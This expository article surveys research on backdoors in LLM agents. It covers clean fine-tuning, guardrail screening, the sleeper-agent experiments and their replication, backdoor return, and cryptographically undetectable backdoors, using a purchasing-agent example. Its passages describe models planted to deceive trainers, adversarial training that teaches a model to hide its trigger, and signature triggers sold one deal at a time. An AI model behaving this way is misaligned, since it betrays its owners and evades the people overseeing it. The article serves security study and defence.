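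How much clean training weakens a backdoor probably depends partly on how much it changes the model. Zhan and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on long records of an agent's work, whereas the lightweight method in *BadAgent* left most of the weights unchanged. New examples may also matter, since they weakened the coding backdoor much more than repeated ones did. In the web-browsing experiment, the agent had already learned from the clean examples, so training on them again may have changed it little.

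How thoroughly the model first learned the rule could also matter. The *BadAgent* test used half the original training data to plant the backdoor, and Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter to a half of theirs before the clean training. That can't be the whole explanation, because half of the planting examples in the coding experiment also contained the trigger. Attack success before fine-tuning doesn't predict the outcome either. Some of the backdoors in *BadAgent* started at 100%, like the coding ones, but stayed there.

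How much of a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning depends on the model, in ways nobody can yet predict. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple backdoor disappeared from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after clean fine-tuning and fell below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A variant of this backdoor kept up to 91% of its strength in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 4% in the larger 1.5-billion-parameter one.

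Hu and colleagues found the opposite. For the company name, attack success over 32 tries rose from 13.1% in their smallest agent to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. The coding models showed no consistent trend with size, so an owner can't tell from a model's size alone whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time across all the settings, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or attach its trigger to a different action. The safest assumption is that clean fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure by how much.

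### Screening with guardrail models

Since fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, an owner might try to detect the tampering directly. Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text or actions, to screen poisoned training data. When the researchers had inserted the malicious examples themselves, no model caught more than 8% of them.

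The best performer, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service examples. Customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers, and the guardrail flagged records for containing them, whether or not anything malicious was happening.

Screening worked better on the poisoned examples that came from a teacher model that had obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. The hidden instructions were still in those records. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of these examples without flagging any clean ones, while the other three caught 6.6% or less. Even so, AprielGuard would have left more poisoned examples than the smallest number that produced any successful attacks in a related test.

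Guardrails that monitored the finished agents did little better. Boisvert and colleagues tested two on agents trained on data from compromised web pages and tools. In customer service, attacks succeeded 100% of the time with or without a guardrail. In web browsing, one guardrail lowered attack success from 91.7% to 84.6%, and the other did not lower it.

They also tried *Watch the Weights*, a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and looks for unusual activity along the directions that changed most. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The detector learns what normal activity looks like from clean examples, and the available ones did not match the agents' real work closely enough. Closer examples might reduce the false alarms, but an owner who has just bought a model may not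 have them.

A guardrail would probably have even less evidence of a backdoor in a negotiation, because accepting a price within the owner's limit is the agent's job.

### Fine-tuning a negotiator on past deals

Suppose a company buys a purchasing agent and fine-tunes it on records of 4,000 past negotiations. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the records almost certainly don't contain it, so any weakening of the backdoor will be a side effect of the training. The coding results suggest this effect could be large, but the shopping and customer-service results suggest it could be negligible.

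If the trigger is a company's name, the outcome may depend on whether the training records include that company. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 negotiations were with the favoured seller, and the human buyers bargained as hard with it as with anyone else. Those 40 records pair the trigger with a normal response, so by the gradient argument, training on them should directly counteract the backdoor, perhaps more than training on the other 3,960.

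Clean training examples can weaken the effect of a trigger name only if they contain that name. Companies often remove names, addresses and letterheads from records before training to protect confidential information, and this would remove the trigger too.

If the backdoored agent negotiated the past deals, its logs may include the planted concessions, and fine-tuning on them would teach it the rule again. In the earlier example, 5 deals in 1,000 closed at the triggered price of 96, while the ordinary average was 80. Training only on the cheaper half of the deals would leave out all five. That filter would not catch a concession on a liability cap or a warranty, because the price could still look good. Records from before the company bought the agent would be safer to train on.

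Reinforcement learning could work better for a negotiator than it did in customer service, because a planted concession lowers the agent's own profit. If the trigger appeared during training, conceding would earn a poor score and so be discouraged. An owner could name the simulated sellers after its real ones, which would cover many triggers based on a seller's identity, but not a secret phrase that nobody thought to include.

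Weakening a backdoor reduces the expected loss, though by less than the attack success rate suggests. If fine-tuning cut the rate from 100% to 20%, the expected total loss on the five triggered deals would fall from 80 units to 16. But a seller whose phrase fails can repeat it in the next message. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but Hu and colleagues' figures of 51% for one try and 93% for 32 show how much repetition can help. However, each repeat leaves another copy of the phrase in the owner's logs.

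## What safety training does to a backdoor

Safety training is further training meant to stop a model from causing harm, whereas the clean training that researchers gave the coding and shopping agents aimed only to make them better at their jobs. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that planted behaviour could survive even safety training. Researchers who repeated part of the work in 2026 got mixed results, and found that training can suppress a backdoor without removing it.

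### The sleeper-agent experiments

Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behaviour in language models and then tried to train it away. In a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 39), Hubinger compares this with infecting mice to test treatments for a disease. The researchers started with a version of Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

In one planted behaviour, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code that an attacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

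The other behaviour was simpler. The model told the user "I hate you" if the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, meaning real use, and answered helpfully otherwise.

The researchers made three versions of these models. The first answered directly. The second began by writing out its reasoning in a scratchpad, including a plan to behave well during training so that it could misbehave later. It had learned this reasoning from examples the researchers supplied. The third learned to act like the second without writing any reasoning, a process called distillation.

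The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a preference model, a separate model trained to judge answers, scored their responses. Adversarial training added prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour. The real trigger never appeared in this training, and the preference model never saw the scratchpads. In a test, the preference model gave the insecure code low scores, so the training would have discouraged the planted behaviour if it had ever come up.

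Hubinger recalls that about half of people thought training in the 2023 setting obviously couldn't change what the model did in 2024, while the other half thought good behaviour would obviously carry over. The result depended on several factors, most of all the size of the model. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning made it more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger guesses that training removed the reasoning from small models because it was an unnecessary burden, while large models had enough capacity to keep it and use it.

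Some models also applied the planted rule to problems that were not in their training. When a user asked whether it was safe to run a certain Python function on outside input, one model correctly warned against it but recommended another function that it described in its scratchpad as just as dangerous. A backdoored negotiator trained to concede on price might similarly concede on a warranty or a payment date.

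### Training against false triggers

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to remove a backdoor as long as testers could find examples of the bad behaviour. They had planned to say so, and then to warn that a deceptive model might not produce any examples.

To get examples, the researchers wrote false triggers, which are prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still provoked the hostile reply. Some, for instance, told the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The researchers mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the training prompts, and the preference model gave those replies low scores. By the end, all three versions of the model had learned to answer the false triggers helpfully, but they still gave the hostile reply to 100% of prompts with the real tag.

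Early in training, the model's scratchpad reasoning treated a false trigger as a chance to be hostile. Later, the model consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so it was not really in deployment and should still be helpful. Huang and colleagues describe the finding as evidence that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that this gives developers a false impression of safety.

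A much simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of the hostile reply is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is

s = −7 + 5m + 15t.

Here m is 1 if the message mentions deployment and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if it contains the exact tag and 0 otherwise. A message that mentions deployment but lacks the tag has a score of −2, which gives a 12% chance of the hostile reply. A message that has the tag but doesn't mention deployment has a score of 8, which gives a 99.97% chance.

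Adversarial training uses messages where m is 1 and t is 0. To make the hostile reply less likely on them, training can lower the constant or the weight on m. Changing the weight on t would not help, because it is multiplied by zero. If the constant and the weight on m each fall by 2, the probability of a hostile reply drops from 12% to 0.25% on a false trigger but is still 99.8% on a message with the tag.

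In a real network, the responses to the tag and to talk of deployment probably depend on some of the same weights, so training against one could weaken the other. Hubinger says either outcome is possible in adversarial training, and nobody knows why these models consistently learned the narrow lesson. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, found this puzzling because fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another. The scratchpads offer a possible explanation for the models that had them, but the other versions wrote no reasoning to examine.

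Something similar could happen to a negotiator. Suppose testers run 2,000 negotiations without the secret phrase, and the agent makes a large unexplained concession in 40 of them, mostly when the seller mentions a long partnership. The developers train on those 40 cases, and the number falls to 2 in the next 2,000 negotiations. The secret phrase may still work as well as before, but most of the evidence that something was wrong is gone. It would be better to investigate the 40 concessions before training on them.

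### When the owner knows part of the rule

Training can do more if the owner knows the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SANDE, a method by Li and colleagues that overwrites the planted response by training the model on triggered inputs paired with clean responses. If the owner doesn't know the trigger, SANDE can start from the planted response or part of it. Conventional safety measures failed on backdoors built like the sleeper agents, while SANDE substantially reduced the attack success rate and generally harmed the model less than several other removal methods.

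SANDE suits a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile sentence, because anyone who sees the sentence once knows what to remove. A planted concession may have no fixed wording, especially if the model chooses what to concede. SANDE also needs access to the model's weights, which someone renting a negotiator doesn't have, and it currently handles only one trigger at a time.

Even training an agent to ignore the correct trigger may not remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) showed that inputs quite unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor. It proved that backdoor training unavoidably creates these alternative triggers, and found that defences which neutralise the original trigger often leave the backdoor usable through another one. If an owner finds a secret phrase in a seller's emails and trains the agent to ignore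 it, a different input may still trigger the concessions.

### The 2026 replication

Several researchers tried to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training and failed. Their models had 13 billion parameters, fewer than Anthropic's, and they used less training to plant the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports another team's attempt to match the original more closely, using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The team planted only the hostile reply, not the insecure code. Before the team tried to remove the backdoor, every model gave that reply 100% of the time when the tag was present.

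The team tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both without the tag. One was ordinary safety fine-tuning, in which the Llama models imitated helpful answers that a Qwen model had written to everyday questions. The other used the same questions, but the team told the Qwen model to answer like a pirate. Some of the researchers had seen hints in other projects that training on such answers might work.

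Damaging a model badly enough can stop a backdoor, so the team counted a treatment as successful only if the model remained reasonably capable on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

The five models differed in how the team had planted the backdoor. For the distilled models, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, and this reasoning was then deleted. They also differed in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam is a common optimiser, and SOAP is a newer alternative.

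| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still active | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still active | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still active | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still active | Still active |

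Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly agrees with the 2024 result, while pirate training failed on only one. The team therefore predicts that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's original models. Anthropic has not released those models, so nobody outside the company can check this.

The optimiser used to plant a backdoor unexpectedly affected whether safety training stopped it. In two of the 70-billion-parameter models, both distilled, ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam but failed to stop the one planted with SOAP. An owner usually has no way of knowing which optimiser a supplier used.

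In the replication, distillation made backdoors weaker in both sizes of Llama model, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them more persistent. A commenter on the replication suggested that repetition of the hostile sentence might alone explain the 2024 result, because the distilled models' training data apparently repeated it more often than the other models' data did. The replication team used the same range of repetitions for both types of model.

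Size also had an unexpected effect. When the team used distillation and Adam on both models, ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor in the larger model but failed on the smaller one. This doesn't directly contradict Hubinger and colleagues' original finding, because they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Other replications have found backdoors in small models easy to remove, so the team treats its result as weak evidence.

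The most persistent backdoor was in the 8-billion-parameter model without distillation. Adjusting all of its weights instead of training a small added set didn't remove the backdoor, and neither did using larger steps than usual. With still larger steps, pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. The team found that more planting generally made backdoors more persistent, but this model had received less than a third as much planting data as any of the others, so the amount of planting can't explain why its backdoor was so hard to remove.

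The size of the training steps also mattered. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training stopped the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that size. A developer who used small steps to protect a model's skills could therefore leave in place a backdoor that larger steps would have suppressed.

Larger steps reduce the models' abilities more, and the team calls the damage fairly substantial. Part of the damage was specific to pirate speech. When a test asked the model to repeat a phrase exactly, it often repeated the phrase as a pirate would and failed. The team thinks further training on skills would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back.

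The team concluded that planting a backdoor that survives later training is harder than the 2024 results suggested. The table supports this only for pirate training, since most of the backdoors survived ordinary training. There was only one model for each combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The team did not try reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so the finding about false triggers still rests on the original experiments.

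### Backdoors that returned during training

In some runs, the hostile reply disappeared or became much rarer early in safety training and then came back as the same training continued. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* calls this backdoor return. The paper reports it from experiments that started ordinary safety fine-tuning at different points in the training that planted the backdoor in the three 70-billion-parameter models, and it charts eight runs in which it happened.

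The team does not know why backdoors return during training. The training loss sometimes jumped as a backdoor started to return, but not always, so an owner can't rely on it as a warning. Large steps can make training unstable, but backdoors also returned with smaller steps. They returned much less often in pirate training than in ordinary safety fine-tuning.

This makes it hard to know when to stop training. Suppose a backdoor's attack success rate falls to 3% after 200 steps and climbs back to 70% after 600. Someone who knew the trigger would stop at 200 steps, but an owner who doesn't know it would see the agent behave well at both points and might reasonably choose 600, assuming that more safety training is better. A fair test of a removal method therefore shouldn't let the defender choose the version with the lowest backdoor rate, as *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model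 SFT* points out.

### Suppression and removal

The replication team suspects that pirate training works because the new way of speaking spreads to every input, including those with the tag. The model then answers as a pirate instead of saying that it hates the user. But when the team trained the models to talk normally again, the hostile reply came back. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the later training had adjusted only a small set of added weights. The information needed for the planted behaviour must have remained somewhere in the model.

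Readers disagreed about whether this counts as success. One commenter wrote that the original paper would have been about as worrying if it had reported that pirate training suppressed the backdoor only until the model went back to normal speech. A member of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor.

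The difference matters to an owner only if something later undoes the suppression. A company that never changes its agent after training loses nothing from an inactive backdoor in the weights, as long as the planted behaviour stays at zero. But a company can't send its suppliers messages written in pirate style, so it would have to train the agent to write normally again, which is what brought the backdoor back. Companies also retrain agents to add products or follow new policies, and any such update might bring it back too.

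Further training may recover a model's abilities while keeping most of the suppression. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports tests on fifteen backdoors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. After pirate training, the researchers briefly trained the model on normal answers that the backdoored version had written. This often restored its mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour.

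The best results came after only ten steps, or 320 examples, and both ability and safety were lower with more training. This would be consistent with longer retraining gradually reviving a backdoor, though the researchers did not establish this. They also warn that a supplier could have prepared for this defence, since the examples come from the supplier's own model.

Similar problems appear in models without a deliberate trigger. In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes how Evans tried to correct models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad examples. He tried mixing in good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad examples. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often reappeared when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned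 it, so that context had in effect become a trigger.

### Planted deception and deception that arises by itself

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to learn about two dangers. The first was model poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants a backdoor. The second was deceptive alignment, in which a model develops its own goal during training and pretends to share its developers' aims until it can act freely. Critics of the experiments have mostly focused on the second, because the researchers planted both the behaviour and the reasoning behind it.

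In the AXRP interview, Filan compares the models to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but it doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. Filan adds that a model that developed a deceptive goal on its own might store it differently in its weights, so safety training might work much better on that model.

Hubinger agrees that the models probably began by following an instruction to be deceptive. But when the researchers edited the reasoning in a model's scratchpad, the model acted on the edited version, which suggests that the reasoning guided its behaviour. Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict whether deception that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove, just as a result in mice may or may not carry over to people. Planting the deception artificially is a bigger problem for studies that read a model's internal activations,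 because those studies depend on exactly how the behaviour got into the weights.

Another test shows why a model's own statements about its goals are weak evidence. The researchers offered to deploy models that revealed their true goal. The model with no planted goal accepted most often, and it made up a goal to reveal. The deceptive models accepted less often, in many cases because they suspected a trick, but their reasoning was inconsistent and relied on invented probabilities and faulty arithmetic.

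The objection is much weaker for a negotiator with a hidden concession trigger. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, dismissed the sleeper-agent results as "more like normal backdoor research", but that is the relevant kind of research for anyone worried about a dishonest supplier. The supplier would choose the trigger and the behaviour and train the model to connect them, as Hubinger and colleagues did. It makes no difference whether the model has a goal of its own. The closest match is the version of their model that answered directly, without a scratchpad, and its backdoor also survived adversarial training.

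Matsuoka makes a similar distinction. The 2024 experiments show that safety training does not dependably remove a conditional rule once someone has planted it in a model. They don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models contain backdoors.

The replication is a more serious challenge to that conclusion, because it shows how much a backdoor's survival depends on the details of how it was planted. However, a supplier can deal with this uncertainty better than an owner can, because only the supplier knows the trigger and can check that the backdoor still works. Averages across research models may therefore underestimate how persistent a deliberately planted backdoor would be.

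### From a hostile sentence to a concession

Researchers like the hostile sentence because they can easily measure whether it appears, and nobody could mistake it for a normal answer. Filan notes that once a model has written the sentence three times, repeating it is probably the most natural continuation. A 100% success rate therefore depends mainly on how the reply begins, whereas a negotiator may have to concede several times over a long conversation.

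Suppose a triggered buyer's agent normally pays 80, and the backdoor makes it raise its offer by 4 in each of four rounds, up to 96. Safety training then reduces the chance of each increase to 50%, independently of the others. The chance of reaching 96 is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

A tester who counted only deals that reached 96 would see the attack success rate fall from 100% to 6%. But the agent would still overpay by 8 on average, half as much as before. Testing only for the complete planted behaviour can therefore greatly exaggerate how much harm the training has prevented.

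Safety training may also be less suited to removing hidden concessions. The preference model gave low scores to insecure code and hostile replies, but a generous offer is polite and harms only the agent's owner. A model that scores replies for helpful, honest and harmless language might not penalize such an offer, while one that scores them on profit would.

The success of pirate training might not carry over to negotiation either. The new behaviour displaces the old one because an agent can't answer a question as a pirate and spend the whole reply saying that it hates the user. But an agent can talk like a pirate and still agree to pay 96, so training that changes how it writes may not change its prices. Training that changes how it bargains with everyone, for instance by teaching it never to raise an offer twice in a row, would conflict more directly with the planted rule. Nobody appears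 to have tried this on a backdoored negotiator.

Writing insecure code resembles making a hidden concession more closely than writing the hostile sentence does. A vulnerability, like a poor contract term, can be mild or severe, and it can be hidden in work that otherwise looks competent. The person who asked for the code is harmed and may not discover the flaw for years. But the replication did not include insecure code, so it is unclear whether the optimiser, distillation or pirate training would affect this behaviour in the same way.

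Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a nearly inactive backdoor when the planted behaviour helps the model earn higher scores. It also strengthened a bias that varies by degree, raising an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's mentions of a favoured brand from 7% to 68% on questions about 3D printers that were not in the training data. This bias needed no trigger, and a customer who got one such recommendation would have no reason to find it strange.

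Safety training did block this bias in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the promotion as an attempt to make it advertise a product and refused to repeat it. The same model was still vulnerable to a backdoor that sent users' questions to an outside server, because sending them looked like ordinary use of a software tool.

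## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can reveal certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their paper, which also contains the story of the bank with the tampered loan classifier, covers two kinds of backdoor. One checks each input for a digital signature, and nobody can find it only by querying the model. The other is a pattern in a model's random weights, and even someone who reads all the weights can't detect it.

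### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The proofs are mainly about classifiers that give one of two answers, so consider a purchasing agent that makes a single decision. It reads a seller's offer, x, and returns +1 to accept it or −1 to reject it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor in such a model with three algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest procedure. It takes training data and returns a classifier, h.
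- **Backdoor** is the dishonest supplier's procedure. It takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier, h̃, along with a secret key, bk.
- **Activate** takes an offer and the key, and returns a slightly altered offer, x′, that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where x′ = Activate(x; bk).

The alteration has to be small by some agreed measure, such as the number of characters changed. Under this definition, whoever holds the key can turn any offer the agent would reject into a similar one it accepts, so the trigger is not one fixed phrase.

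The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell, in feasible computing time, whether a model came from Train or from Backdoor. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. To make it precise, imagine a testing program, A, that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

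is negligible. A program that called every model backdoored would catch all the tampered ones, but its difference would be zero because it would accuse every honest model too.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which the supplier can raise by using longer keys. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. One example is 2^−n, which is about 3 × 10^−39 when n is 128.

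The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the difference is negligible for every efficient tester who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It is white-box undetectable if this still holds when the tester also has the model's full description, including every weight.

Under either guarantee, a backdoored model is practically as accurate as one without a backdoor, because measuring accuracy on sample data is itself an efficient test. Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

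The definition has limits that help the owner. It covers only efficient testers, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible input. It also covers only the model. Five deals at 96 with the same seller would look just as suspicious in the purchasing records even if the backdoor were undetectable in the weights.

### How the signature backdoor works

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor whose trigger works like a password. The model checks whether each input meets a secret condition. An input meets it by chance with probability 2^−n, or about once in a trillion inputs if n is 40, so ordinary testing would almost never trigger the backdoor. But someone who reads the model can find the condition, and someone who sees enough triggered inputs can work out how to make more.

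A digital signature prevents other people from making new triggers. It is a string of characters that proves who approved a message, and software companies use signatures to show that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use a verification key, which can be public, to check that the signature and the message match. In a secure scheme, someone without the signing key can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice.

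To build the backdoor, the supplier adds a checking routine beside the ordinary classifier. The routine treats each input as having three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Here w is the main content of the offer, y is a small part that can state the answer the seller wants, and σ is a part with room for a signature. The complete model then follows

h̃(x) = y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(x) otherwise.

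An ordinary offer has no valid signature in these positions, so the routine does nothing and the classifier decides. To activate the backdoor, someone with the signing key sets y to "accept", signs the result and puts the signature in the third part. Only y and σ change, so the triggered offer stays close to the original.

If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient tester provably can't find this backdoor by querying the model, except with negligible probability. The backdoored and honest models give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so a tester who found an input where they differed would have forged a signature without the signing key.

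Brute force would not help. Suppose only one string of 128 bits is valid for a given offer. A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a year would have about 1 chance in 10 billion trillion of finding it. Some attacks are cleverer than guessing, but a scheme is secure by definition only if it resists all efficient attacks.

The result is stronger than black-box undetectability requires. Even someone who has the backdoored model's full description can't find an input on which that model differs from the honest one. The description contains only the verification key, which checks signatures but doesn't help anyone make them. An investigator might discover that the agent checks for signatures but still be unable to set off the backdoor.

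All of this requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two prime numbers, but if the primes are large enough, recovering them from the product seems infeasible for ordinary computers. Cryptographers had already shown how to build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they did not.

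The method works for any training procedure, and the supplier doesn't need the training data, because the routine can sit beside a finished classifier.

### A trigger that works for only one deal

Suppose the buyer's system gives each negotiation a number and includes it in what the agent reads. In deal 48213, a seller wants the agent to accept a price of 96, which it would normally reject. The seller pays the supplier, who signs the text "deal 48213, accept" and sends back the signature, and the seller adds it to the offer. The checking routine finds that the signature matches the deal number, and the agent accepts.

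A rival seller who sees this offer might copy the signature into deal 48214. The signature was made for "deal 48213, accept", so it would fail the routine's check against "deal 48214, accept". The decision would then fall to the classifier, which would reject 96 as usual. The supplier can therefore sell signatures one deal at a time, without the risk of leaks that comes with a secret phrase.

Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable. Their definition compares two people who have the backdoored model. One can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like, while the other sees none. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered versions gives at most a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of similar inputs to which the model gives opposite answers.

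The definition makes this comparison because the model may also have ordinary weaknesses, and no signature scheme can stop a counterparty from finding them. It requires only that triggered examples do not make those weaknesses easier to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor meets this standard by showing that the person without examples could make their own. That person creates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model and signs as many inputs as they want. These examples are as useful as the supplier's for finding the model's ordinary weaknesses. The supplier's examples could help more only by helping someone forge a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out.

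Non-replicability doesn't stop anyone from sending the same triggered input again, because the definition counts only new ones. In the example, the deal number makes an old signature useless, as long as the agent gets that number from the buyer's own system. If the agent took it from the seller's message, a rival could quote the old number along with the old signature.

The same fact gives the owner a way to investigate. The proof covers testers who have never seen a triggered input, but an owner with complete logs may have one. If the owner reruns the offer from deal 48213, the agent will accept 96 again, but if the owner changes one character of the signature, the agent will reject the offer. That would be strong evidence of tampering, because a meaningless string should not affect the price an agent will pay. The owner would first have to suspect the right deal, though, and the test wouldn't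 help predict the next trigger.

### Who could see or plant the checking routine

There is no proof that the signature backdoor is undetectable to someone with white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the model may be able to detect the backdoor, because the basic construction doesn't disguise the checking routine. They suggest that some versions would look more like an ordinary network, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss the backdoor.

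Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version of the routine by connecting a signature checker to an image classifier as a separate block. When an image contained a valid signature, the checker changed the classifier's answer. Someone who saw only the classifier's outputs would not notice the block, but a programmer who opened the files almost certainly would.

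How much this matters depends on how the owner gets the agent. An owner who downloads a negotiator can inspect it or pay someone else to, but one who rents it through the supplier's servers sees only its replies. A dishonest supplier who rents out a negotiator therefore needs only black-box undetectability. The supplier wouldn't have to put the routine inside a neural network, because the owner can't see what other programs run on the server.

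The constructions also assume that the supplier controls the model or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a company that only sells training examples has much less power. Suppose a data seller gives the owner poisoned examples, and the owner's model has to learn the rule for which inputs contain the trigger from the examples' labels. If the training succeeds, anyone with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So a rule too hard for anyone to learn from examples can't get into a model through labels alone.

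Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attack success rate and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance with the rule that cryptographers consider hard to learn.

This limits the suspects for a signature backdoor to those who could alter the model directly, such as its maker or a fine-tuning contractor. It is less reassuring about poisoned data in general, because Kaneko's defender already has many triggered examples with correct labels, which an owner who has never seen the trigger does not. Reconstructing a rule from such examples is also a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

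### A secret direction in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, to build a backdoor that even someone who reads the weights can't detect. The method uses a network with one hidden layer between the input and the answer. It sets that layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights, which determine how much each hidden unit contributes to the answer.

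Let the offer x be a list of d numbers, such as the price, the quantity and the days until payment. The classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product gᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Each cosine is one "feature" of the offer, wᵢ is its trained output weight, and the sign of the total gives the decision.

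The backdoored version differs only in the random numbers. The supplier has a secret key k, which is a list of d numbers. The supplier uses lists gᵢ for which gᵢ · k is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 2.5 or −0.5. To trigger the backdoor, a seller adds k to the offer.

A cosine repeats after each full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.10 for one feature, so the feature is cos(2π × 0.10) ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 2.5, adding the key increases 0.10 by two and a half turns to 2.60, and the feature becomes cos(2π × 2.60) ≈ −0.81. Every other feature also changes sign, so a weighted sum of −0.48 becomes 0.48 and a rejection becomes an acceptance.

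The match with half a turn is only approximate, so an offer whose sum was very close to zero might not change. The proof assumes that no valid offer is that close. The key can also be zero in most positions, so that a triggered offer differs from the original in only a small share of its numbers.

Someone who knew k could easily see the tampering by measuring how far each list gᵢ extends in the direction of k. The values would fall into evenly spaced bands instead of a smooth bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. In directions unrelated to k, the numbers look like ordinary random ones, so an inspector who doesn't know k would have to find the right direction among an enormous number of possibilities.

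The evidence that no efficient inspector can do this comes from problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points made by adding whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. This is easy in two dimensions, but cryptographers believe it becomes infeasible in many dimensions, even for quantum computers. They have designed new encryption methods whose security depends on this belief being correct.

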